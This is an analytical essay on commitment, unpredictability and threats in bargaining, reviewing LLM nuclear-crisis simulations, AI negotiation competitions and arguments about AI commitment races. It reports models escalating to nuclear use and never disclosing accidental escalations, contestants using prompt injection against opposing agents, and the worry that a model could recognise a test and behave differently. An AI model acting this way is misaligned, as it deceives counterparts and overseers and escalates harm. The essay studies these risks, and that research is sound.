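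In some of the study's most striking passages, the models repeat these briefings. On the first turn of a game against Claude, Gemini wrote that it deliberately used its "intuitive with bravado" style and unpredictable behaviour as tools. Neither side had acted yet, so the only reputation Gemini could have had was the one in the profile. Another remark is about an unpredictable reputation that would keep opponents guessing. Payne introduces it as an example of Gemini's reasoning, but his footnote attributes it to Claude, playing Beta against a copy of itself.

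The opponents' judgements have the same problem. Payne writes that the models' views of each other emerged organically, and one of his examples is GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as erratic and dangerously willing to take risks. But GPT-5.2 wrote this on the third turn and explicitly based it on the leadership profile.

Payne expected this criticism. He replies that every model played both Alpha and Beta and kept its distinctive style on either side, and that models given the same profile behaved very differently. This is a good reason to think that the profile was not the whole cause. GPT-5.2 also played Beta, yet Payne counted no cases of it using unpredictability as a strategy. But he does not break his counts down by side, so it is unclear how often Gemini reasoned this way when its own profile called it cautious and deliberative.

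Two passages suggest that models can also recognise this advantage without the profile's help, when events provide it. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. After one such accident, Gemini, playing Alpha, wrote that it would exploit the "madman" impression it had made on Beta. GPT-5.2, also playing Alpha, wrote after its own accident that it now had a "madman" window, because Beta might think it willing to escalate unpredictably. The profile still probably explains much of the wording, and perhaps how often Gemini used it.

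Language models may have learned from nuclear strategists that seeming irrational can be an advantage. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to de-escalate a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Published text used for training would therefore contain far more of the threats than of the doubts.

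### What the game rewarded

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

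A simpler explanation is that models may have refused to concede because they understood the rules and briefings they were given. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and a player that conceded got no settlement in return. Several briefings also warned that backing down would cost the leader his allies or encourage challenges around the world.

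Ellsberg's critical risk shows why coercion works poorly in such a game. A player that is behind near the deadline will lose if it holds back, and can hardly do worse by escalating. If complying is as bad for it as being punished, its critical risk is 100%, and no threat short of certain punishment can make it comply. GPT-5.2 reasoned in much this way on the last turn of a contest over minerals, writing that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

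Neither model could offer an opponent safety in return for compliance, so the games provide little evidence about assurance. Assurance therefore cannot explain why Claude's selective unpredictability beat Gemini's general unpredictability, even though that result might seem to support McManus's preference for situational madness.

Nuclear threats rarely seemed to work. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at or above the level of nuclear signalling, and after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 of those conditional threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently, but their success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%.

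Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after a turn with no threat, so these figures alone cannot show whether the threats worked. A rate of 10% would mean the threats had some effect, while 40% would mean they made matters worse. The near-equal rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude suggest that opponents were responding mainly to something else, such as the territorial balance.

It is also unclear when the models could read each other's signals. Payne describes signals in one appendix as a way to communicate within a turn, but states in another that neither side saw the other's signal until the following turn, when it also saw the other's move. If the second description is correct, a signal could not deter the other side from the move it was about to make. It could only warn about later turns or add to the record of whether each side did what it had signaled.

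Accidents distorted the results further. When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would raise the action by one to three steps, and it told only that model that the change was unintended. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and in both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict and that Payne's charts count them as the models' own behaviour. This criticism is fair for the totals, but it does not affect the comparison between Gemini's stated reasons and Claude's.

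None of the models ever disclosed that an escalation had been accidental, although the simulation prompted them to consider telling the opponent. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. An accident could therefore make a model seem reckless, but unlike the rocking of Schelling's boat, it didn't warn the opponent of the danger they were both in.

Payne also had each model play one game against a copy of itself, which shows what can happen when both sides use the same approach. Two Claudes, which rated each other's threats as credible, reached the nuclear part of the ladder by the fourth turn, and one won on the seventh. Two Geminis got there on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But with only one game per model, and not all in the same scenario, the differences may not come from the models alone.

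### Whether the behaviour carries over to other tests

Newer versions have since replaced all three of Payne's models, as he expected. The closest comparison is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini, on 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a state on one decision and chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model answered each version of the question five times.

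The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of these answers, but every model chose to use them less than 2% of the time. In Payne's study, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne's figure counts whole games, in which both players have many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single use is enough to count. If each of 40 decisions in a game carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 55% of games would include at least one use. Payne's scoring and briefings, and each side's reactions to the other's escalation, could account for much of the remaining gap.

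The comparison gives particular reason to doubt that Gemini has the character of a madman. Jensen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Payne tested Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72% of the escalation prompts, more than any other model tested, so an opponent who knew the question could usually have predicted its answer. It recommended no escalation 58% of the time and nuclear use 1.9% of the time, both the highest rates of any model tested.

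Other models were unpredictable for reasons unrelated to strategy. Across all eight models, the five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 42% of prompts, DeepSeek's model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, with only the order of the options changed. An opponent might find such a model as hard to predict as a poker player who mixes his bets, but the player chooses how often to bluff. A government relying on the model would be as uncertain as its enemy about the model's recommendation.

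The benchmark also supports the suspicion that Payne's leader profiles mattered. Jensen and colleagues placed different countries in otherwise identical situations. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. But if changing only the country's name can triple the rate, a paragraph describing a leader as dramatic and unpredictable could plausibly have a large effect.

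GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 4.2 percentage points when added sentences said the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. GPT-5.2 changed in the same direction under Payne's deadlines, but by much more, whereas this test had no deadline.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model a single decision at the end of a scripted crisis in which only its own side has nuclear weapons and nobody can retaliate. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A willingness to strike that depends on the language used is a poor basis for a lasting reputation.

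When the models could reject the listed options, they were more accommodating than Payne's players. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" and invited the models to propose something else. In 14 of 24 answers on arms control, the models chose this option and proposed conditional cooperation. Payne's ladder included concessions, but none conditional on the other side making one too.

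Panda and Reddie object more broadly to treating any of these games as evidence about nuclear crises, because the games produce data about language models, not people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise does not claim that its models directly mirror human decision-makers or states. The objection is sound for predictions about human leaders but weaker for predictions about AI agents, although a model playing a fictional premier may act differently from one with real money or authority at stake.

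### Bargaining over money and goods

In a price negotiation, unlike in Payne's game, both sides can usually gain by reaching agreement. A tough tactic may therefore win a bargainer a larger share of that gain, but it may also lose them the deal.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models haggle over prices, trade resources and divide money. In this early test, a model could raise its payoff by about 20% against a standard GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. The tactic is closer to Schelling's bankrupt government, which gets help because it cannot support itself, than to a madman's threat. Its success is surprising because a seller desperate for money should be willing to accept less. GPT-4 may have responded to the plea, where a calculating buyer would have pressed harder, because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful.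 GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a model trained to bargain for its user might concede less.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other well over 100,000 times. Warm agents, which were friendly and asked questions, tended to do better overall and reach more deals. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value, but their conversations were more often long, and long conversations tended to end without a deal.

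The competition therefore suggests that a dominant agent gets a larger share of each deal but runs a greater risk of reaching no deal. Whether it gains overall depends on how much larger its share is and how many more of its negotiations fail. Suppose that an accommodating agent gets 50 out of 100 and closes 90% of its deals, for an average of 45. A dominant agent that gets 60 has to close at least 75% to do as well. At exactly 75%, the extra failures leave its owner no worse off, but its opponents' average falls from 45 to 30.

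These results are associations, since the contestants chose their agents' styles and may have differed in skill. Dominance is also different from apparent irrationality, and human experiments on anger are only a rough guide to how a model would respond to a furious opponent. No agent in either study could bind itself in a way that its opponent could verify. If an agent declared that it would never go above a certain price, its opponent could not be sure it meant it, as with Schelling's resolute buyer.

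Some contestants used prompt injection, a method with no close human equivalent. They wrote messages that the other model would treat as instructions. A threat has to change what the victim thinks will happen if he refuses, but an injected instruction can work on a model that never weighs the consequences. An agent is safer from this tactic if it cannot take orders from the messages it receives, much as a customer is safer from a racketeer who cannot find him.

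## Whether capable AI agents gain by becoming less flexible or less predictable

An AI agent that cannot take orders from incoming messages has lost an ability and is safer without it. Some researchers worry that more capable agents, or their owners, will find reasons to give up other abilities too, including the ability to concede. Put together, their concerns form an argument with five steps:

1. AI agents will bargain in situations where their interests partly conflict.
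2. Against an opponent who responds rationally, an agent that is visibly inflexible or reckless wins concessions.
3. AI agents, or the people who deploy them, can acquire these traits more easily than people can.
4. When some do this, others will do the same.
5. So more capable agents may end up in deadlock more often.

An agent can be inflexible without being unpredictable. A vending machine, for example, never lowers its price, and buyers know it. An agent that accepts or rejects offers at random is unpredictable, but it may accept a terrible offer. Inflexibility and unpredictability win concessions in different ways and have different drawbacks, so an agent may gain from one but not the other.

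### Loyal agents with conflicting owners

Two AI agents that do exactly what their owners want can still conflict if their owners want different things. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to serve its user from the "horizontal" problem of getting several users or machines to cooperate. One of their examples is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car might make room if it could be sure that the first would keep moving and not stay in its lane.

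Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, but already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to commanders in battle. They expect many more agents to act as personal assistants and representatives, so agents will probably have conflicting interests. How often they will haggle is less clear, because most shops post a price and agents may do the same.

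### Who gives way to an inflexible agent

An inflexible agent gains only if its opponents give way. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a widely cited forum post, describes agents that would give way because they choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Kokotajlo calls these consequentialists "bullies", because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and "cowards", because they give in to a credible threat even if it was made to exploit them. If an opponent has already committed to demanding 8 out of 10, such an agent accepts the remaining 2.

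People often don't bargain this way. In the Jena experiment described earlier, responders could have committed to demanding €10 of the €12, but most asked for about half. A language model that has learned from human behaviour, or whose owner has told it to refuse insulting offers, might also turn down €2.

Inflexibility can also be a weakness if others can adapt to it. Hammond and colleagues mention Red Lobster, a restaurant chain that committed itself to offering unlimited shrimp at a fixed price. Customers took advantage of the offer, and some have blamed it for the chain's bankruptcy. A commitment wins concessions only if the other side's best response is one the committed party wants.

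A reckless agent also faces the assurance problem, and the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found in current models would make it worse. Someone who gave in to such a model would have little reason to expect it to behave better afterwards.

### Why stubbornness may come easily to software

Kokotajlo argues that an advanced AI could make devastating commitments far more easily than people can, by altering its own code. People who swear revenge may change their minds the next day. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how badly things would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to any threat she liked.

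Threats need conditional commitments. Dafoe and colleagues think people seldom manage to make such commitments alone, probably because they would have to bind themselves to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Most conditional commitments in society may be agreements between several parties, such as contracts. Software can follow complicated conditions without the lapses of memory or nerve that people have.

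The ability to commit is useful for cooperation too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does gives the other a reason to cooperate. But the ability can also help extortionists assure victims that they will be spared if they comply, an assurance that madmen find difficult to give. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. If the hacker can commit to restoring the data after payment, the victim has more reason to pay.

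Owners can benefit from stubborn agents without becoming stubborn themselves. In strategic delegation, a principal gains by sending an agent whose aims or limits differ from the principal's own. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorises a buyer to spend at most $16,000. Giving an AI agent such a limit may take one line of instructions.

Suppose a machine is worth 100 to a buyer and costs a seller 60 to supply. Both use AI agents that settle halfway between their limits. If the agents have the true limits, the price is 80 and each owner gains 20. If the buyer gives her agent a fixed limit of 70, and the seller's agent can see this, the price falls to 65. The seller can do the same by telling his agent to accept no less than 90.

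| | Seller's agent has a limit of 60 | Seller's agent has a limit of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent has a limit of 100** | Price 80; buyer gains 20, seller 20 | Price 95; buyer gains 5, seller 35 |
| **Buyer's agent has a limit of 70** | Price 65; buyer gains 35, seller 5 | No deal; both gain 0 |

Both agents act rationally within their instructions, and either would bargain over any price its limit allows. But their owners are now playing chicken. If both choose the stubborn limit, they lose a deal worth 40 between them. As with the house buyer's bet, one stubborn agent is enough to lose a deal if its owner has misjudged the other side.

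The tactic also fails if the agent can ask its owner for a higher limit, because the seller will wait for it to do so. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to take humans out of the process. It may also be enough for the human to be hard to reach. If the buyer has to approve any increase and is on a long flight, her agent is committed to its limit until she lands.

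Having a human in charge doesn't guarantee flexibility. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. If an agent's owner can intervene but never does, the owner bears the risks of a commitment without the bargaining advantage, because opponents still expect the owner to step in.

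An agent may also become stubborn without anyone intending it. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers in a simple negotiation game. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of opponents could become badly overconfident. For example, if all its training partners eventually gave in, it would learn to hold out without ever having met another agent that did the same.

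### Why unpredictability is harder to sell

Software can choose at random more reliably than people, who fall into patterns. Random choice helps an agent hide its next move, as in the coin-guessing game, but does not by itself make an opponent concede.

Chance may be more useful for making moderate threats, such as the earlier threat of a 12% chance of punishment. A person would have trouble proving that he would stick to those odds, but an AI agent could show its opponent a fixed rule that draws a random number and punishes 12% of the time. Nobody could predict any one draw, but the threat would depend as much on the agent being unable to change the rule as on chance.

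Owners have reasons to avoid other kinds of unpredictability. A company that sells an AI negotiator has to tell customers what it will do, and somebody has to pay if it ruins a deal or breaks the law. Armies and criminals may worry less about customers, but an erratic agent can still attack the wrong target or reveal their plans.

The demand for reliable products does much less to discourage inflexibility than unpredictability. A hard spending limit is an ordinary safety feature that also acts as a commitment. A buyer may cap her agent at 70 only to prevent fraud, but a seller who knows about the cap faces the same refusal to go higher as if she had set it to gain an advantage. Agents could become hard bargainers even if every owner wanted only a dependable assistant.

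### What inspection would change

People can only guess at each other's intentions, but one AI agent could in principle read another's code. It could also run a copy of that agent many times to see how it responds to different offers. Hammond and colleagues note that such transparency could build trust, although reading one another's code had not yet found practical uses.

Inspection would affect different sources of bargaining power in different ways:

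| What the agent relies on | What an opponent could learn | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed rule to punish defiance** | The agent will follow the rule | The threat becomes more credible |
| **Pretended irrationality** | The agent would back down if defied | The threat fails |
| **A secret plan** | What the plan is | The opponent can prepare for it |
| **A random draw** | The odds, but not the result | The threat still works if the odds are high enough |
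| **Erratic behaviour** | How often the agent does harm, even after compliance | Giving in may look pointless |

An AI agent that feigned madness would therefore be in an even weaker position than a sane leader who did the same. An opponent able to read Gemini's reasoning in Payne's games would have had good reason to think the model was calculating.

However, even a good test might make successful threats more common. Suppose, as in the example of ranting, that 40 of 1,000 agents would really punish defiance and the rest are pretending. Only 4% are genuine, so an opponent whose critical risk is 10% resists them all. Now suppose that a test identifies every genuine agent and catches 90% of the pretenders. The 40 genuine agents pass, along with 96 pretenders. An agent that passes is about 29% likely to be genuine, so the opponent gives in to all 136. A perfect test would stop the pretenders,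 but the opponent would still give in to the 40 genuine agents. More owners would then have a reason to build agents that really punish defiance.

Inspecting a language model is much harder than reading a short program. The model's instructions show what its owner has asked for, but not whether the model will follow them or whether the owner will replace them later. Running a copy gives better evidence of whether the model follows its instructions, unless it recognises the test and behaves differently.

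Owners may not want full inspection either, because it could reveal the highest price they would pay. A buyer could avoid this by giving her agent a limit of 70 and never telling it that the machine is worth 100 to her. Inspection would then confirm the limit without revealing that she would pay more.

### The commitment race

Agents that can easily make and prove commitments have reason to enter a commitment race. Kokotajlo argues that among consequentialists, the agent that commits first can largely control the behavior of those that commit later.

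"First" and "later" here describe which agent responds to the other's choice, not the order in clock time. Suppose agent A studies agent B's code on Monday and works out that B will demand 8 out of 10 on Tuesday whatever happens. A's best reply is to settle for 2, so B has effectively moved first even though A decided a day earlier.

Learning about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage. Extra information normally can't hurt someone who decides alone, because he can ignore it. It hurts A because B can expect A to read B's code and adapt. If B knew that A would never look, B's demand could not influence A, and B would have to adapt to A's choice. Similarly, Schelling's letter-writer would be better off if everyone knew that he received no mail.

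Thinking about its opponents can put an agent at a disadvantage. If it reasons for long enough, it may work out what they have committed to and find that its best choice is to submit. It therefore has an incentive to commit before thinking about them, which is also when it is most likely to make a bad commitment.

An agent can have a strong incentive to commit before studying its partner. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units, and four out of five partners would accept 2, while the fifth would refuse anything below 4. An agent that commits immediately does best by demanding 8, which it gets 80% of the time, for an average of 6.4. If it studied its partner first, it could demand 8 from most partners and 6 from the rest, for an average of 7.6. But if the partner uses the delay to commit to demanding 8, the agent gets only 2.

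Let q be the chance that the partner commits first during the delay. Studying the partner is better for the agent only if

7.6(1 − q) + 2q > 6.4, that is, when q is below about 21%.

If the danger is greater than that, the agent commits without knowing enough and loses one deal in five, all of which a better-informed agent would have made.

### When both sides have tried to be fair

AI agents can end up in conflict even if they only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different standards of fairness. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the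 most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

Both standards are reasonable, but they can give quite different answers. Suppose A and B have to share 10 hours on a computer. A can use all 10 hours, while B has work for only 5, and each values every hour it can use equally.

| Standard | A's share | B's share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 5 hours | 5 hours | The product of the gains is 25, the highest possible |
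| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | Each gets two-thirds of what it could use |

If A has committed itself to the second standard and B to the first, each treats the offer the other considers fair as an attempt to cheat it out of 1 hour and 40 minutes. A short discussion before they committed might have settled the matter, but by the time they meet, neither can change its standard.

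Kokotajlo thinks the problem is especially dangerous for "updateless" agents, which follow whatever policy looked best before they learned about their own situation. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and an agent with limited computing power still has to decide how long to think before it becomes updateless.

### Would clever agents fall into the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent may fail to foresee such a disaster and make a wiser commitment. In his account, the agent will balance the benefit of thinking longer against the danger of committing too late, and so will commit sooner than would otherwise be best, when it may not yet be clever in the ways that matter.

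Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, even though people can make commitments. Kokotajlo answers that some AI agents may be harder to retaliate against and may worry less about their reputations if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents. He adds that people do fight, especially when there is no authority over them. He hopes that an agent foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many similar arguments and so be incapable of hurting anyone, but he would not count on it.

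These replies show only that a commitment race is possible, and Kokotajlo himself was not certain that it would be a big problem. Its likelihood depends largely on his assumption that agents submit to whoever commits first. An agent that refuses unfair demands often enough makes them unprofitable, so nobody gains by hurrying to make them. But this policy is also a commitment, and the two AIs with different ideas of fairness both followed it.

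Owners also seem more likely than current language models to start the race to commit. A model has learned a great deal about how people bargain before anyone asks it to negotiate, so it can hardly commit in complete ignorance. But an owner in a hurry can still give it a fixed limit without learning anything about the other side.

### When partners can walk away

An agent has less reason to be inflexible if its partners can deal with someone else. If it insists on 8 where a flexible agent would get 5, and a share w of its partners walk away, it averages 8(1 − w), which is more than 5 only if w is below 37.5%. The same threshold applies if an opponent has no other partner but refuses such demands at random, so an opponent who refuses slightly more than 37.5% of the time makes insisting on 8 worse than being flexible.

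This calculation assumes that the agent gets nothing after a partner leaves. If it can find another partner, it can lose many more partners and still gain. The last column below shows the case where each new attempt reduces the value of an eventual deal by 10%.

| Demand, out of 10 | Share of partners it can afford to lose with one attempt | Share it can afford to lose with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
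| **6** | 17% | 67% |
| **7** | 29% | 80% |
| **8** | 37.5% | 86% |

A large market therefore helps the stubborn agent as well as its partners. How easily a partner can find somebody better matters more. A partner who faces a demand for 8 out of 10 can accept 2 or look for a flexible agent who would leave her 5. She will walk away if looking costs her less than 3. Stubbornness should therefore do badly in a busy online market and better between a factory and its only supplier, or between two countries that share a border. It may do best in extortion, because the victim doesn't choose the blackmailer and can't switch to a less demanding one.

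Partners who deal with an obstinate agent repeatedly can punish it if they remember its behavior. But as Hammond and colleagues point out, an owner can easily create and destroy agents, so an owner might replace one that has a bad reputation. The replacement would also lack any useful reputation for firmness that the old agent had built, unless opponents could inspect its rule and see that it was firm. Hammond and colleagues think a reputation for carrying out threats may often be impractical, because the agent has to absorb the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment.

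### A simulation in which maximisers lose

In *Rationality in context*, Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020) simulated bargaining among agents that could neither choose nor leave their partners. In each run, the program paired 100 agents at random for 10 to 20 rounds before giving everyone a new partner.

Each pair of agents could share a surplus of 4 per round, but only after at least one of them had lowered its demand. The agent that lowered its demand first got 1 per round for the rest of the match, and the other got 3. If both lowered their demands at the same time, each got 2 per round. An agent's main choice was how long to hold out.

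Klein and colleagues tested one type of agent that used its past experience to estimate how long opponents would hold out, then chose whatever maximised its expected payoff. In every setting, these maximisers earned less than experimenter agents, which behaved the same way 90% of the time and refused to give in at all the other 10%. In the main version, the maximisers also earned less than agents that never gave in.

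The maximisers did badly because they underestimated how much they could gain by being tough. An agent that outlasts its opponent learns exactly when the opponent gives in, but an agent that gives in first learns only that the opponent would have held out longer. This distorted the maximisers' evidence. To test this explanation, Klein and colleagues added agents that refused to give in as often as the experimenters did but ignored what they learned from refusing. These agents earned significantly less than the experimenters, so the experimenters' advantage came largely from better information.

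Learning is an advantage in the simulation, although it can be a disadvantage in a commitment race. The two cases differ because nobody in the simulation could inspect an opponent before a match and exploit its readiness to learn and adapt.

Klein and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is too narrow an account of rationality, because a rational agent must also look after the quality of its evidence. However, the maximisers in their simulation considered only the payoff from the current match. An agent that also counted the value of information for later matches would sometimes rationally refuse to give in, so the simulation does not show that irrational agents beat rational ones.

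An agent that never gives in also does worse as more of the others refuse to give in. Suppose a share h of the population never gives in and the rest always give in at once. The first group averages 3(1 − h) a round and the second averages 2 − h, so the two do equally well when h is one-half. At that point, neither agent gives in in a quarter of all pairs, and those pairs produce nothing. Everyone averages 1.5, compared with 2 if everybody gave in at once.

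Wealth affected which agents could survive while bargaining hard. When Klein and colleagues added moderate living costs, the agents that always gave in survived most often, although they earned the least on average. Agents that started with extra wealth could survive long periods without a deal, and as a group they ended up bargaining harder than poor agents. The average wealth gap between the two groups grew from 50 to 85. A company that runs thousands of negotiations could likewise tolerate a stubborn agent's failures more easily than someone selling one house.

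### Whether greater capability brings more deadlock

Capable agents should be better at finding deals as well as making threats. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will, on balance, make people better off. They argue that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when both sides have them, as when two chess players both train harder, while improvements in cooperation add up. They also argue that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

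The chess comparison works poorly for the power to commit, because two bargainers who both commit themselves may lose the deal, as in the earlier game of dividing 10. Chess players can still finish their game when both have trained. Dafoe and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that their argument applies best to coercion that only transfers wealth and destroys nothing.

More reliable commitments could even lead to worse outcomes for a while, because deadlock becomes more common in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model as commitments approach perfect reliability. Real agents may do better than this model predicts if they can choose to back down and accept a penalty, as the players in Dutta's version can.

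Speed could also make deadlock more harmful. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the fall, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues use this crash, which was not a bargaining failure, to show how fast-moving agents can leave people little time to react. They also warn that commitments by a few agents could set off others across a network.

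Many agents are likely to run on the same few models, which may also matter. If two identical agents play chicken and choose in the same way, one cannot commit while the other yields. Either both commit and get nothing, or both stay flexible and get 5. An agent that ignores the resemblance may commit in the hope that the other won't, but one that recognises it has a reason to stay flexible, since its opponent will probably do the same. Dafoe and colleagues call this kind of reasoning superrationality and note that it requires more mutual understanding than an ordinary equilibrium does.

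## Defences against commitments and reckless threats

An agent that bargains with its own copy may have a reason to stay flexible, but most bargainers face opponents who think differently. They need other defences against an opponent who has committed to a demand, or who seems reckless enough to carry out a ruinous threat. Most known defences work by making threats unprofitable. These defences can discourage an opponent who is still deciding whether to commit, but once he has committed, many of them have no effect or make matters worse.

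### Being unreachable or unable to comply

In Schelling's view, the best defence is to do the forbidden thing before anyone can threaten to punish it. His example is a police officer with numbered tickets that nobody can erase. If the officer writes down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him. Someone who can't act at once may be able to commit to acting. He can also share the danger with others, as people do through insurance, so that the threat visibly matters less to him.

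Other defences remove the threatened party's ability to comply. A bank's time lock stops its staff from opening the vault early, and a rule against changing recorded grades protects university teachers from pressure. A trade negotiator may have instructions that cover only cheese and cars, so that a foreign government can't use the talks to threaten a tariff on something else. Schelling also suggested that the law could confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to collect from, though he admitted that this might be impractical.

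A secret ballot stops voters from proving that they obeyed a threat, but the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to show their ballots, a thug could order them to do so and punish anyone who refused.

All these defences depend on discouraging the threatener before he commits himself. Schelling warned that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the threat comes from someone already committed to it. Suppose a robber has set a bomb that he cannot disarm and that will explode unless the vault opens within ten minutes. A time lock would have discouraged him if he had known about it, but now it only prevents the staff from saving themselves. Even if the commitment can still be undone, the two sides may disagree about how, because each way out leads to different terms.

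### Laws against paying

Schelling cites England as an example of a country with a law against paying, since it once treated buying off pirates on its coast as a grave offence. Pirates have less reason to threaten a village if they know it cannot pay. Such a law therefore protects most villages, but it looks cruel because it punishes the victims, and it leaves any village that the pirates threaten anyway worse off.

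Under a 1991 Italian law, the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family, much as Schelling imagined a man evading extortion by having a court impound his property. Kidnapping for ransom later became rare in Italy, but it had been declining since the late 1970s and the police had also become better at catching kidnappers, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police.

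The same question now arises with ransomware. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies from paying ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans for a ban covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is still uncertain whether such bans reduce attacks.

A ban on ransom payments may have to be very effective before it deters anyone. Suppose an attack costs a gang $10,000 and a victim who pays hands over $200,000. Attacking is profitable as long as more than 5% of victims pay. If a ban cuts that share from 40% to 10%, the gang's average takings fall from $80,000 to $20,000 per attack, but attacking is still profitable. Victims who obey the law then lose their data without gaining any protection. A gang that attacks any poorly defended network may not check whether its victim is allowed to pay, and it may be able to sell the stolen data to someone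 else.

The ban must also be credible. A hospital might pay to save its patients, and a gang may doubt that any government would prosecute the hospital for paying.

### Refusing every threat

A person or an AI agent can adopt a similar rule without a law, by never giving in to threats. In the earlier coercion example, the threatener gains 10 if the victim complies, loses 5 if he lets the matter drop and loses 50 if he punishes her. If he knows that she always refuses, he gains nothing by bluffing and would lose another 45 by binding himself to punish, so he does best to leave her alone.

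The policy works only if the threatener learns of it in time and responds to it. If he committed himself earlier, or is an obstinate type who punishes however much it harms him, the victim loses 100 when she could have lost 10.

Whether refusal is worthwhile therefore depends on how many threateners it can influence. Suppose 100 people are in a position to threaten the victim. Some are obstinate, and the rest look at her policy before deciding. She can recognise bluffs and ignores them, so a calculating threatener has to bind himself to punish. Her total losses are as follows:

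| Obstinate threateners among the 100 | She always yields | She always refuses | She refuses 26% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 1,000 | 500 | 167 |
| **20** | 1,000 | 2,000 | 668 |

Always refusing is better than always yielding only if fewer than 10 of the 100 are obstinate, which is the victim's 10% critical risk applied to a whole policy.

Refusing about a quarter of the time deters just as well. A calculating threatener would then succeed 74% of the time and average −5.6, which is slightly worse than the −5 he gets by making no threat. The victim also loses less, on average, when she meets somebody obstinate. But threateners have to believe that she would refuse that often. As with the 12% threat, an AI agent could prove this more easily than a person.

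If a victim who otherwise refuses to yield to threats makes an exception for threateners who are truly obstinate, other people have a reason to make themselves obstinate too.

A refusal policy is easier to adopt than most of the alternatives because nobody else has to agree to it. A party that expects to win by committing first will not welcome the policy, and may hurry to commit before the victim commits to refusing.

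### Telling a threat from a hard offer

An agent that refuses to give in to threats must be able to recognise them. Schelling distinguished threats that only describe the speaker's incentives from threats to do something the speaker would otherwise have no reason to do. A shopkeeper who warns that he will match a rival's price cut may be describing what he would do anyway out of self-interest, in which case ignoring the warning will not stop him.

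A different test is whether refusing leaves someone worse off than if the two parties had never met. A buyer who rejects a price of $11,000 for a boat is no worse off, but the householder who refuses a robber is much worse off.

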